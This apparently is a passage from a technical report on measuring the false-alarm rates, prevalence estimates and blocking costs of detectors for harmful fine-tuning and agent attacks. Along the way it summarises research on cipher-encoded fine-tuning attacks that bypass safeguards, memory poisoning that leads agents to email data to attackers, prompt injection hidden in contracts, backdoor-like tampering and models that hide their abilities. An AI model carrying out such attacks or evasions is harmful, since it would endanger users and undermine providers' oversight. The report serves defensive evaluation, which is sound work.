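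Part of the detector checks one task at a time, such as summarising a dialogue. It raised no false alarms in 430 such checks on the same 30 clean models, yet the complete detector flagged 1 of the 30. This can happen because the complete detector checks the tasks on which a model has changed most, where harmless oddities are most likely to turn up.

Earlier drafts of Leong (2026), *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, mistakenly treated related attacks as independent trials. The study tested whether successful attacks on the long-term memory of AI agents always leave a certain trace. In one group, all 24 successful attacks left it. If these were 24 independent trials, the rate of exceptions would be below 14%. But the attacks came from only 7 scenarios, and counting scenarios instead raises the limit to 35%. After recounting every group this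 way, Leong withdrew all claims to have met the study's preregistered limit of 10%.

### What a test with no false alarms proves

If a detector's false positive rate is *f*, the chance that it raises no false alarms in *n* independent benign jobs is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *f* is about 3/*n*. By this "rule of three", a detector that raises no false alarms in *n* such jobs has, with 95% confidence, a false positive rate below about 3/*n*.

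The super-agent had no false positives. If it ran 100 audits of benign jobs, as the single agent did, its false positive rate could still be as high as 3% (the 95% upper limit by the rule of three). At that rate, the example provider's PPV would be 1.6%. This limit assumes that the audits are independent. If they provide only as much information as five independent jobs, the upper limit is 45% (calculated with the exact formula, because the rule of three is too crude for such a small number).

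The next table applies the rule to the example provider, with a sensitivity of 56.2% and a prevalence of 1 in 1,000.

| Independent benign jobs with no false alarm | Upper limit on false positive rate | Lower limit on PPV |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 16% |
| 5,300 | 0.057% | 50% |
| 50,000 | 0.006% | 90% |

An evaluator must therefore test a detector on about 5,300 benign jobs, with no false alarms, to show that at least half its flags are correct. If one false alarm occurs, the requirement rises to about 8,400 jobs. If attacks are ten times rarer, both numbers grow tenfold.

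A detector that meets the standard can easily fail such a test. One whose true false-alarm rate is half the permitted 0.056% would still raise at least one false alarm in 78% of tests on 5,300 jobs. A detector can pass reliably only if its true rate is far below the permitted one or the test is much larger.

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports tests of a scanner for add-ons that extend what AI agents can do. The scanner caught 250 of 270 malicious add-ons and flagged none of 270 benign ones, for which the paper gives a 95% interval of 0% to 1.4% on the false positive rate. If 1 add-on in 1,000 were malicious, the PPV could be anywhere from 6% to 100% across that interval. The benign add-ons were also easy cases, because the researchers had generated them to contain nothing malicious. They note that real add-ons often run other programs and connect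 to the network, and would be a harder test.

### Other detectors of harmful fine-tuning

Researchers have published several alternatives to the auditing agent, some with far more impressive headline figures, but few of those figures include a false positive rate for whole jobs.

Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, built a probe, a simple classifier whose input is the numbers a model computes internally while processing a prompt. They tested it on Llama 3.1 70B with seven covert encodings, three of which were absent from the probe's training data, and on six benign fine-tunes plus 57 small ones, each on a different school or university subject. The probe's accuracy was 96.8% to 100% on the encodings and at least 99.6% on the benign models' test sets. OpenAI's content-moderation tool flagged almost none of the encoded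 requests.

The probe judges one prompt at a time after the customer starts using the model, so its error rates apply to monitoring, not to screening jobs. Youstra and colleagues describe its false positive rates as "low to moderate". Even a low rate per prompt can add up to frequent false alarms for each customer, as with scans of single training examples. They tested only attacks that use encodings and did not test attackers who adapt to the probe.

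A second approach gets the fine-tuned model to describe its own training. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model to have known habits, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained a small add-on, the adapter, that makes any of these copies report its habit when asked. Attaching the adapter to a model that someone else has fine-tuned may reveal what that model has learned.

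The adapter was tested on nine models with covertly encoded attacks, a type it had not been trained on. A summarising program turned each model's answers into five guesses about its hidden behaviour, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. Over five runs per model, 57.8% of runs succeeded, and seven of the nine models had at least one successful run.

That is close to the auditing agent's 56.2%, but the two figures aren't comparable, because the auditing agent's sensitivity was measured under a limit on false alarms. The adapter's test included no benign models, and five guesses gave it five chances to name something bad. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter has a high false positive rate, because it tends to make models report habits from the adapter's own training set.

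In one of their side experiments, 33.0% of answers from adapted models that had learned to hide their abilities contained an admission of something like this. The same admission appeared, falsely, in 15.8% of answers from other models with different hidden faults. Each such answer therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 2.

Another result suggests that fixing this could reduce sensitivity. When the researchers added harmlessly fine-tuned models to the adapter's training, models with certain hidden faults reported them in 25.6% of answers, down from 40.5%. The researchers suspect the harmless examples made the adapter less likely to report harmful behaviour.

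*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) compares the internal states of the original and fine-tuned models on 10 to 30 prompts. The method filters out changes that seem to reflect only writing style, then measures what remains. In the main tests, on a model with half a billion parameters, it perfectly separated clean training from training in which 1% of the examples contained harmful medical advice. Tests of the model's answers detected nothing until the harmful share reached 7.5%.

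Parekh gives the false positive rate as below 2.5% "by construction". The threshold is two standard deviations above the average score of clean models, and about 2.3% of values in a normal distribution lie beyond that point. The figure therefore assumes that the scores are normally distributed. With no assumption about the distribution's shape, as many as 20% of benign jobs could exceed the threshold. The paper doesn't state how many benign models were used to calculate the average, and jobs from a provider's customers would vary far more than repeated training runs on one subject.

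The spread of clean scores also depends on the model. In one of the four model families Parekh tested, clean scores varied about a thousand times as much as in the main family, and separation was clearly worse. All four models had 2 billion parameters or fewer, so it is unknown how well the method works on commercial models. Even if the 2.5% figure is right and sensitivity is perfect, the example provider's PPV would be about 4%.

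Of these studies, Sun and colleagues' has the best data on benign models. Their detector looks for a related kind of tampering, in which a model inserts the attacker's chosen content, such as a place name, whenever it performs a particular task. It first finds the tasks on which fine-tuning changed the model's predictions most, then searches the answers for recurring phrases that the original model never produces.

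In their main set of 108 tampered models, the detector flagged 57 and named the right task for 56 of them. When the tampering had worked well, it named the right task for 45 of 53 models. Besides the 30 clean models above, the researchers audited 48 more, each fine-tuned on a different task, and the detector flagged one or two of them depending on the random seed. The likelihood ratio is about 16, which would give a PPV of 1.6% at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000.

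The recurring false alarms came from verbal habits that models had learned from their training data, which is the kind of change fine-tuning is meant to produce. One model, trained on harmless dialogue summaries, kept writing "make sure", and another used the word "record" in almost every answer. When the detector checked all 141 candidate tasks instead of the three most changed, it flagged 21 of the 30 clean models.

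| Detector | What it judges | Harmful models tested | Benign models tested | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing agent (Egler and colleagues) | A job | 8 | 5 | 1 in 100 audits |
| Probe (Youstra and colleagues) | A prompt | 7 | 6, plus 57 small ones | "Low to moderate", per prompt |
| Introspection adapter (Shenoy and colleagues) | A finished model | 9 | None | Not measured in this test |
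| CANARY (Parekh) | A finished model | Number not stated | Number not stated | Below 2.5%, by assumption |
| Localize-and-Detect (Sun and colleagues) | A finished model | 216 | 30, then 48 more | 3.3%, then 2.8% on average |

None of these tests used anywhere near the 5,300 independent benign jobs needed for a convincing result. The highest false positive rates come from the study that reports most clearly how many clean models it tested, and it would be unwise to assume that the other studies would have found lower rates if they had tested as many.

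### Which benign jobs are in the test

Testing a detector on more benign cases doesn't help if they are the wrong kind. The detector that Leong studied looks for attacks in which someone plants an instruction in an AI agent's memory, and the agent later follows it by emailing information to the attacker. It uses only the order of the agent's actions, and it caught 98% of successful attacks.

Leong originally measured false positives only on sessions in which someone had planted an instruction but the attack had failed. The detector flagged 62 of these 601 sessions, or 10.3%. Leong then ran 4,160 sessions without attacks, using 13 models, in which agents did ordinary tasks such as looking up a deadline and emailing it to their team. The detector flagged 41.2% of them. If 1 session in 100 were an attack, the PPV would be 8.8% at the first false positive rate and 2.3% at the second.

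The detector flagged benign sessions because it had learned to associate attacks with retrieving something from memory before sending an email, which useful assistants also do often. It flagged every benign session with this sequence and none without it. The false positive rate was 24.7% when retrieval was optional and 57.6% when the instructions required it. Across models, the rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how often they retrieved from memory.

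Flagging a session only if the email also went outside the organisation eliminated false positives on the benign sessions, because those emails all went to colleagues. When Leong tested this rule on 129 legitimate emails to clients, vendors and auditors, it flagged 58. The revised paper withdraws an earlier recommendation to use the detector as a first filter.

Detectors of prompt injection, in which text that an AI agent reads contains hidden instructions, have the same weakness. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compared their false positive rates on different kinds of harmless text. One detector flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 66.9% of the harmless data that software tools returned to agents in one benchmark. Across detectors, rates on ordinary text did not predict rates on tool data, but rates on one set of tool data predicted fairly well how detectors ranked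 on another. A test on the right kind of harmless data can therefore be informative even if the data isn't the provider's own.

A detector can score well on a standard test and still flag most benign cases that closely resemble attacks. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), a standard probe had a nearly perfect AUROC on the usual test but flagged 80% of "clean twins", benign cases matched to the attacks, and 98% of harmless look-alikes. Training with such cases cut these rates to 17% and 11%, and the new probe still caught nearly all plain-text attacks. Both probes scored almost the same on the usual test, so a buyer relying on it could not have known which one raised fewer false alarms.

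OpenAI's moderation tool missed the attacks and also flagged 10.75% of the examples in HelpSteer, one of the benign fine-tuning datasets that Egler and colleagues used. One flagged example was a reflection on why people fear death. A provider that rejected any dataset with at least 10% of its examples flagged would have rejected HelpSteer and accepted most of the attackers' datasets.

Their five benign jobs were a reasonable choice for finding an auditor's weak points, since at least two were deliberately hard. They are a poor basis for estimating a provider's overall rate, which depends on how common each kind of job is:

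overall false positive rate = sum over kinds of job of (share of benign jobs × false positive rate for that kind)

Suppose a detector flags 0.1% of ordinary benign jobs and 10% of hard ones. If 40% of the benign test jobs are hard, its false positive rate in the test is about 4%. If only 2% of customers' benign jobs are hard, the rate in use is 0.3%. At the auditing agent's sensitivity, the example provider's PPV would be 1.4% with the test rate and 16% with the rate in use. If developers publish a separate rate for each kind of job, every provider can calculate the overall rate for its own mix of jobs. Separate rates also show which customers would receive most of the false alarms. In this example, hard jobs make up 2% of benign jobs but account for two-thirds of the false alarms.

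A provider can measure its overall false positive rate much more easily than an outside researcher can, because it has the customers. It could run the detector silently on a month of real jobs and count the flags, without knowing which jobs are attacks. If attacks are rare, nearly every flag is a false alarm, so the share of jobs flagged is only slightly above the false positive rate. If there were at most 1,055 false alarms in 100,000 jobs, that month's false positive rate would be about 1.1% or less, even if 1 job in 100 were an attack. The provider would still have to allow for customers who repeatedly submit similar jobs, since those jobs form clusters too.

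The provider can't measure the detector's sensitivity from the same month of jobs, because it doesn't know how many attacks went unflagged. It still needs test attacks for that.

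## How common attack jobs are and how a provider could find out

No company is known to have published a count of the attack jobs that customers submit to its fine-tuning service, so the example provider's prevalence of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption. Published figures on AI misuse are little help in checking it, because they are counts of things like banned accounts and offensive chat messages. A provider could get a better estimate from its own jobs, but only if it investigates some of the jobs that its detector does not flag.

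### What abuse reports count

OpenAI regularly reports on people who misuse its models, but nobody can calculate a rate of misuse from the cases it describes. It disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The cases in its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) include a fake dating agency and fake law firms. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts whose users generated social media posts. OpenAI chose these cases to illustrate kinds of abuse, and one network can include many accounts.

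Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, while Anthropic had reported 1.45 million for the previous half-year. This almost eightfold rise doesn't show that abuse grew as much. Anthropic also acts against accounts that break its terms of service or its rules on supported regions, and more users or better detection would raise the number too. Even with the total number of accounts, one could calculate only the rate of bans, not the prevalence of attack jobs.

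### Where the 8% figure comes from

The best-known proxy for the share of attack jobs is the 8% prevalence of malicious queries used in *PreAct-Bench*. The paper cites two studies of chatbot users for this figure but doesn't show how it derives 8% from them.

In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) sampled messages that people typed into a public demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, during two weeks in spring 2023. Of 10,166 messages, 7.10% were toxic, meaning offensive or otherwise undesirable. Jailbreaking attempts, in which the user tried to trick the chatbot into producing toxic content, made up 1.75%.

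For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) let people use OpenAI's models for free and without an account if they agreed to share their conversations. Detoxify, an open-source classifier, flagged 8.12% of the users' messages. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05%, and 88.51% of those were sexual. The researchers also searched for seven popular jailbreak prompts and found that at most 1,297 of about 205,000 users had tried one.

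The table shows what the example provider's flags would be worth if attack jobs were as common as each of these things.

| What the study counted | Share | PPV at that prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Messages flagged by either tool (Zhao and colleagues) | 10.46% | 87% |
| Messages flagged by Detoxify (Zhao and colleagues) | 8.12% | 83% |
| Toxic messages (Lin and colleagues) | 7.10% | 81% |
| Messages flagged by OpenAI's tool (Zhao and colleagues) | 6.05% | 78% |
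| Messages flagged by both tools (Zhao and colleagues) | 3.73% | 69% |
| Jailbreaking attempts (Lin and colleagues) | 1.75% | 50% |
| Users who tried one of seven jailbreak prompts (Zhao and colleagues) | At most 0.63% | 26% |

False alarms look like a minor problem if we use the figure closest to 8% as the base rate, but half of the flags are wrong if we use the jailbreaking figure, which is closer in meaning to an attack on safeguards.

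These rates also vary by chatbot. *ShareChat* (2025) reports average toxicity scores ranging from 0.0088 for Perplexity to 0.0407 for Claude.

Detoxify gave a higher rate than OpenAI's tool for users' messages on four of the five platforms, but a lower rate for chatbots' answers on four of the five.

Attacks are probably much rarer among fine-tuning jobs than toxic messages are among chats, because an attack job takes an account, a dataset and usually some money, while anyone can type an offensive message into a free, anonymous chatbot in seconds. None of these studies can show how much rarer attacks are.

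### How the definition changes the count

The answer also depends on whether the provider counts jobs or customers. One of the jailbreak prompts that Zhao and colleagues searched for appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users, an average of about 18 times each. The example provider's 100 attack jobs a month could likewise come from 100 customers or from five, which would change the number of accounts to investigate but not the prevalence among jobs.

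Research jobs are another difficulty. Egler and colleagues bypassed the safeguards of OpenAI's models, but only to test a defence. If a provider receives only 100 attack jobs a month, a few research groups could submit a noticeable share of them.

The largest difference is between counting hostile customers and counting weakened models. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how harmless data weakens safeguards by comparing Llama3-8B, a small open-weight model, before and after ordinary fine-tuning. They measured its internal activity along two directions, one that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and one that separates complying from refusing. On harmful requests, fine-tuning raised the model's compliance score considerably but barely changed its score for recognising harm. This supports Guo and colleagues' explanation that such models still recognise harmful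 requests but no longer refuse them.

The two studies differ on whether particular examples cause the damage. Guo and colleagues found that random examples did about as much damage as selected ones, but Zhang and colleagues report that they can sort a harmless dataset into riskier and safer parts. Open-ended questions with long answers were the most likely to cause damage. If that holds for commercial models, the number of weakened models depends heavily on what customers fine-tune for.

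A content scan would reveal almost none of this. Zhang and colleagues used two similar public collections, Alpaca and Dolly. When Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool on them, it flagged 0.01% of the prompts in Alpaca and 0.00% in Dolly.

These experiments show that accidental damage happens, but they don't measure what share of customers' jobs cause it. If 5% did, the example provider would produce about 5,000 accidentally weakened models a month, 50 times the number of attack jobs. Many of the detector's 999 false alarms might then be correct warnings about unsafe models. If half of them were, 53% of flags would be correct when judged by whether the model is unsafe, compared with 5.3% when judged by whether the customer intended an attack.

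A count of outcomes can also change while customers' behavior stays the same. In the chats that Zhao and colleagues collected, toxic answers were more common than toxic requests in April and May 2023. The share of toxic answers then fell sharply, which they attribute to an update to OpenAI's models in late June.

### From flag rate to prevalence

A provider always knows its flag rate, the share of jobs that its detector flags. This isn't the prevalence, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed attacks:

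flag rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

The example provider flags 1.055% of its jobs, more than ten times the true prevalence of 0.1%. With no attacks at all, it would still flag 1%. Solving the equation for prevalence gives what epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen correction:

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts the false alarms the detector would raise if every job were benign. The denominator adjusts for the attacks the detector misses. Suppose a provider flags 1.2% of its 100,000 jobs using a detector that catches 56.2% of attacks. The estimate depends on the specificity as follows.

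| Assumed specificity | False alarms expected with no attacks | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 100 | 1.96% |
| 99.5% | 500 | 1.26% |
| 99% | 1,000 | 0.36% |
| 98.8% | 1,200 | 0% |
| 98.5% | 1,500 | −0.55% |

The last row gives a negative prevalence, which is impossible. The provider expected 1,500 false alarms but got only 1,200 flags in total. With so many jobs, chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of 300, so the assumed specificity must be wrong for these customers. Reporting the prevalence as zero would hide that error.

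Egler and colleagues recorded one false alarm in 100 benign audits, which is compatible with all five specificities. Uncertainty about sensitivity affects the estimate far less. With specificity fixed at 99%, raising sensitivity from 48% to 64% lowers the estimate only from 0.43% to 0.32%.

The flag rate sets an upper limit on prevalence. If a detector caught 56.2% of attacks and flagged 1.2% of jobs, at most 2.1% of jobs could be attacks, even if every flag were correct. That rules out the 8% proxy for this provider, as long as the sensitivity holds for its real attackers.

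Getting a useful estimate this way is much harder, because when attacks are rarer than false alarms, a small error in the specificity can change the estimate greatly. At a prevalence of 0.1%, an error of 0.05 percentage points in the specificity shifts the estimate by about 0.09 points, which nearly doubles it or reduces it almost to zero. To measure a specificity of 99% that precisely, with 95% confidence, the provider would need about 152,000 independent jobs that it knew to be benign.

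Changes in prevalence are easier to estimate in principle, because a constant false positive rate cancels out when the provider compares two months. If flags rose from 1,055 to 1,155, the correction would imply about 181 more attack jobs. But the number of flags also varies by chance, and only a change of about 160 attack jobs or more would clearly stand out, which is more than the 100 the example provider starts with.

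The false positive rate may not stay constant either. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer complained that a dataset that had once passed the safety checks now failed them with the same settings. Someone replied that an OpenAI update had fixed the problem. In another thread, *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer said that OpenAI had rejected a training file as unsafe although its public moderation tool flagged none of the entries. Nobody has verified either complaint, but a provider that changes its checks can change its flag rate even if the number of attacks stays the same.

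The customers can also change. For example, the restrictions on new and inactive customers in OpenAI's *Deprecations* could have altered both the prevalence of attacks and the false positive rate.

### Attacks that nobody investigates

A provider could instead investigate its flagged jobs and count the attacks among them. Suppose reviewers make no mistakes and confirm 56 attacks among the example provider's 1,055 flags. The detector flagged every attack the provider knows about, so its sensitivity appears to be 100%. It would appear to be 100% no matter how many attacks the detector missed, because the provider learns about attacks only from flags.

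Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when a test's result determines who gets the definitive examination, such as a biopsy. People who test negative rarely get one, so the study doesn't count the cases the test missed.

To look for missed attacks, the provider reviews a random sample of 1,000 of its 98,945 unflagged jobs and finds none. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the unflagged jobs, or about 297, could still be attacks. If 297 were, the detector would have caught only 56 of 353 attacks, a sensitivity of 16%. The true number of missed attacks is 44, and a sample of this size would contain none of them 64% of the time.

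The sample is still useful because it limits the total to between 56 and about 353 attacks, a prevalence of 0.06% to 0.35%, which the flag rate alone couldn't do. But finding a single attack in the sample would raise the estimated number of missed attacks from zero to 99.

Lin and colleagues checked a content filter this way. To save work, they wanted to hand-label only messages that the filter scored above a very low toxicity threshold. They first labelled all 720 messages in a trial set, and estimated from them that the filter would miss only 1 of 48 toxic messages. The 95% interval for the share missed is roughly 0.05% to 11%, which was good enough for their purpose.

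Reviewing 720 messages worked because about 7% of them were toxic. If 1 in 1,000 fine-tuning jobs were an attack, a provider would have to review about 48,000 jobs to find 48 attacks.

A second detector can also help estimate how much the first one missed. In the chats that Zhao and colleagues collected, OpenAI's tool flagged about 46% of the messages that Detoxify flagged (3.73% out of 8.12%). If OpenAI's tool caught the same share of all toxic messages, about 13% of messages were toxic, although the two tools together flagged only 10.46%. This assumes the tools miss messages independently and raise no false alarms. The estimate would be too low if the detectors tend to miss the same attacks, and could be much too high if they raise false alarms.

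### Auditing jobs that passed

Random audits of unflagged jobs avoid verification bias, but they require large samples when attacks are rare. The example provider, which misses 44 attacks, would have to audit about 26,000 unflagged jobs to estimate that number to within about 50%.

It can do better by auditing a larger share of the jobs with higher risk scores. Every job must still have a known chance of selection, and each attack found then counts for all the similar jobs that nobody audited:

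estimated missed attacks = sum over score bands of (attacks found × jobs in band / jobs audited)

In the next table, the provider divides 3,000 audits among three bands. The third column is invented, and a real provider wouldn't know it.

| Risk score | Unflagged jobs | Missed attacks | Jobs audited | Each attack found counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 8 | 4,945 | 30 | 800 | 6.2 |
| 3 to 5 | 24,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 24 |
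| 0 to 2 | 70,000 | 4 | 1,200 | 58 |

If the audits found five attacks in the top band and none elsewhere, the estimate would be 31 missed attacks. Finding one attack in the middle band as well would raise it to 55. Over many repetitions, the estimates would average 44, with a standard deviation of about 25. If the 3,000 jobs were picked at random instead, the standard deviation would be about 38, and reducing it to that of the banded design would take about 6,600 random audits.

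The provider should also audit enough jobs with low scores. If it audited 2,400 jobs in the top band and 300 in each of the others, it would find more attacks, but the standard deviation of its estimate would rise to about 42. A single attack found in the lowest band would then count as 233 attacks, so one chance discovery could dominate the estimate.

Banding helps only if missed attacks tend to get higher scores than benign jobs. That is doubtful for the auditing agent, since jobs just below its threshold were about as likely to be attacks as jobs picked at random. A provider using this agent might do better by basing the bands on other information, such as the age of the account or how the customer later uses the model.

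At an hour each, 3,000 audits would occupy about 21 full-time reviewers for a month. But the relative precision depends mainly on the number of audits, not on the number of jobs they are drawn from, so the provider could do 250 a month with about two reviewers and get an annual figure of similar relative precision. The provider would, however, take a long time to notice a change in attackers' methods.

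Reviewers' errors can ruin even a well-designed audit. The review described earlier would wrongly confirm about 50 of 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged jobs as attacks. Scaled up to all unflagged jobs, that gives an estimate of almost 5,000 missed attacks, when the true number is 44. False confirmations would outnumber real missed attacks unless reviewers were wrong about fewer than 1 benign job in 2,200.

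Human judgement is unlikely to be that consistent. In the trial by Lin and colleagues, four researchers labelling the same messages agreed 96.11% of the time. A disagreement rate of about 4% is tolerable when 7% of messages are toxic, but it is too high when only 0.1% of jobs are attacks.

The provider can have a second team recheck every job that the first team confirms. The second team should use different evidence from the first and should not be told the detector's score. With 3,000 audits, this adds only about 150 reviews.

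Attacks that reviewers fail to recognise need a separate correction. If reviewers recognise only 90% of the attacks they see, finding none in a sample of 1,000 jobs could still leave up to 330 missed attacks, instead of 297. The provider can measure the recognition rate by slipping some known attack jobs into the reviewers' queue, along with benign jobs that resemble them.

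## What errors cost and where to set the threshold

Whether a 5.3% probability of attack justifies blocking a flagged job depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. According to *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, the choice of threshold in medicine should likewise reflect the harm of a false positive and the benefit of a true positive, so the best threshold can't be calculated from test results and true diagnoses alone.

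### When blocking pays

Let C be the cost of blocking a benign job and L the loss that a provider avoids by stopping an attack. If a job has probability *p* of being an attack, blocking it avoids an expected loss of *p* × L and carries an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C. Blocking pays when the first is larger than the second, which rearranges to:

*p* > C / (C + L)

If blocking a legitimate job is as bad as missing an attack, the provider should block only jobs that are more likely than not to be attacks. If missing an attack is nine times as bad, it should block any job with more than a 10% chance of being an attack. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) derives the same rule for a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient, and adds that how bad one error is relative to the other is usually subjective and varies from one clinician or patient to the next.

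Blocking on a flag alone is worthwhile only if L / C exceeds the number of benign jobs blocked for each attack caught. The example provider flags 999 benign jobs and 56 attacks a month, so L must be at least about 18 times C. The required ratio would be 1.8 if 1 job in 100 were an attack, and 178 if 1 in 10,000 were.

Some flags are stronger evidence of an attack than others. The one false alarm in Egler and colleagues' experiment scored 9, and blocking a job with that score is justified only if L is at least about 20 times C. A score of 10 would justify blocking at a lower ratio, but 100 benign audits are too few to estimate how much lower.

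### Whether to loosen the threshold

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's sensitivity against its false positive rate, with one point for each threshold. The AUROC is the area under this curve. A strict threshold gives a point near the bottom left, where the detector flags almost nothing, and loosening the threshold moves the point up and to the right. The slope between two points is the gain in sensitivity divided by the rise in the false positive rate, which is also the likelihood ratio for the jobs that only the looser threshold flags.

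For the auditing agent, the slope between false positive rates of 1% and 5% is just under 1 (60.1% minus 56.2%, divided by 4%). The 4 or so extra attacks caught each month come with about 4,000 more blocked benign jobs, so the change pays only if L is more than about 1,000 times C. (The gain corresponds to only about 6 of 160 attack audits, so this ratio is very imprecise.)

If L is 100 times C, loosening the threshold adds false alarms that would cost about ten times as much as the extra attacks caught would save. A manager who looked only at the average over all flags could miss this, because at the looser threshold the provider blocks 83 benign jobs per attack caught, which is fewer than 100.

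Rousson and Zumbrunn give the general condition. At the best operating point, the slope of the ROC curve is:

slope = ((1 − prevalence) / prevalence) × (C / L)

If 1 job in 1,000 is an attack and L is 100 times C, the provider should stop loosening the threshold once the slope falls to about 10.

A common alternative is to choose the threshold with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The index is nearly the same at both thresholds, 0.552 at the stricter one and 0.551 at the looser one, although the looser one blocks 4,000 more customers' jobs a month. Maximising the index means stopping where the slope of the ROC curve is 1, which at this prevalence is right only if L is 999 times C.

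Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced a way to put both kinds of error on one scale. It uses a quantity called net benefit, for which *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives this formula, with C / L as the odds at the threshold probability:

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − false positive rate × (1 − prevalence) × (C / L)

A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of threshold probabilities and compares it with that of two simple policies, treating everyone and treating no one. The table makes the same comparison for the example provider. It multiplies net benefit by 100,000 jobs to give attacks stopped per month, minus a penalty for false alarms.

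| L as a multiple of C | Block nothing | Block at 1% false positives | Block at 5% false positives | Block every job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −44 | −439 | −9,890 |
| 18 | 0 | 1 | −217 | −5,450 |
| 100 | 0 | 46 | 10 | −899 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 55.2 | 55.1 | 0.1 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 55.7 | 57.6 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 56 | 60 | 90 |

Among these four policies, the stricter threshold is best when L is between about 18 and 1,000 times C. The looser threshold is best from there up to about 2,400 times C, and above that it is best to block everything, which means closing the service. The provider doesn't need a precise estimate of the ratio of L to C, because two managers whose estimates differ by a factor of 50 could still agree on the threshold.

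It should still check how much depends on the estimate. *From Prediction to Decision* (2026), a paper on models that assess financial transactions, assumes that any cost figures used in practice are approximate. It therefore recalculates the best threshold with false positives costing from a quarter to eight times the assumed amount. The model trained with costs in mind kept its advantage in all ten runs at every multiple except the highest, where it kept it in nine.

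### What a mistaken block costs

C includes more than a failed training run. In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, thomas11 disputes a block on a $500 job. OpenAI's checks had flagged the job for harassment, but thomas11 says the data taught a specialised computer language and contained nothing negative. thomas11 had ignored several earlier blocks because those jobs cost only $5. OpenAI didn't charge for the $500 job in the end, but later attempts were stuck at file validation for a week.

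Microsoft doesn't charge for a training run if the finished model fails its safety evaluation. The provider therefore loses a fee when it blocks a model by mistake, while the customer loses mainly time.

The provider may also lose the customer. thomas11 had spent about $35,000 with OpenAI in a year. If 1 in 100 such customers left for a year after a mistaken block, the average loss would be $350 per block. Egler and colleagues paid $120 for their average fine-tuning job, so waiving the fee brings the total to about $470, which the calculations below round up to $500 for C. At $500, blocking on a flag alone is worthwhile only if L is at least about $8,900. The real cost could easily be several times higher or lower, especially since $470 leaves out the customer's own losses.

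Other complaints show what those losses can be:

- Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, works for an organisation that Microsoft had allowed to modify its content filters. Training still failed because some of the data contained violence. The organisation was building a classifier and needed those examples, so Microsoft's standard advice to fix the data and try again was no help.
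- The customer in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* ran the training data through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which passed almost all of it. OpenAI's fine-tuning service then rejected the file without identifying any example to remove.
- In *Fine-tuning blocked*, one customer reports that OpenAI accepted a file for GPT-3.5 but rejected it for newer models. Another complains of spending time and money on a dataset only to have it blocked a month later.
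- The dataset that first passed and later failed, in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, taught a model to plan data analyses. OpenAI told the customer to wait a day or two before retrying the rejected job.

Nobody can calculate an error rate from these posts. People who think a block was fair rarely write about it, the total number of blocked jobs is unknown, and some of the blocks may have been correct.

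Sometimes the check gives no verdict. In *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*, a customer describes three jobs that finished training but then repeatedly hit an internal error in OpenAI's safety evaluation. In *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, several customers with unrelated data report similar errors. A crash can hurt a benign customer as much as a false alarm, but the detector's false positive rate doesn't include crashes.

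The harm from a mistaken block also depends on whether the customer can try again. OpenAI will stop accepting fine-tuning jobs on 6 January 2027, so a mistaken block shortly before that date could be final.

### What the audits cost

Egler and colleagues report that a simple audit, in which the agent could only read the training data and query the two models, took about 24 turns and cost about $1. That is less than 1% of the $120 they paid on average for a fine-tuning job. But it would be 20% of the price of a $5 job, so a provider with many small customers might find auditing every job expensive.

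The example provider would spend about $100,000 a month on simple audits. This version of the agent catches only 20.3% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, so the provider would find about 20 attacks a month, at roughly $4,900 each. If attacks were ten times rarer, each would cost about $49,000 to find.

Giving the agent all its tools makes an audit more expensive, though Egler and colleagues don't report by how much. The agent then catches 2.8 times as many attacks, so the cost per attack caught would be lower if a full audit cost less than about $2.80.

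If the provider blocked every job flagged by the simple version, mistaken blocks would cost it about $24,600 for each attack caught, five times as much as the audits. A more expensive detector could therefore save money overall if it raised fewer false alarms.

One way to get such a detector cheaply is to run an expensive model only on the documents a cheap model flags. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested this on contracts in which someone had hidden instructions aimed at an AI reviewer. Anthropic's small Haiku model screened every contract, and a stronger model rechecked the ones it flagged. The recheck added 0.02 cents per document and eliminated the false positives without missing any more attacks. On harmless control texts, it cut the share flagged from 80% to zero. Using Haiku alone with a 95% confidence threshold saved the 0.02 cents but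 caught 84.4% of attacks instead of 90%.

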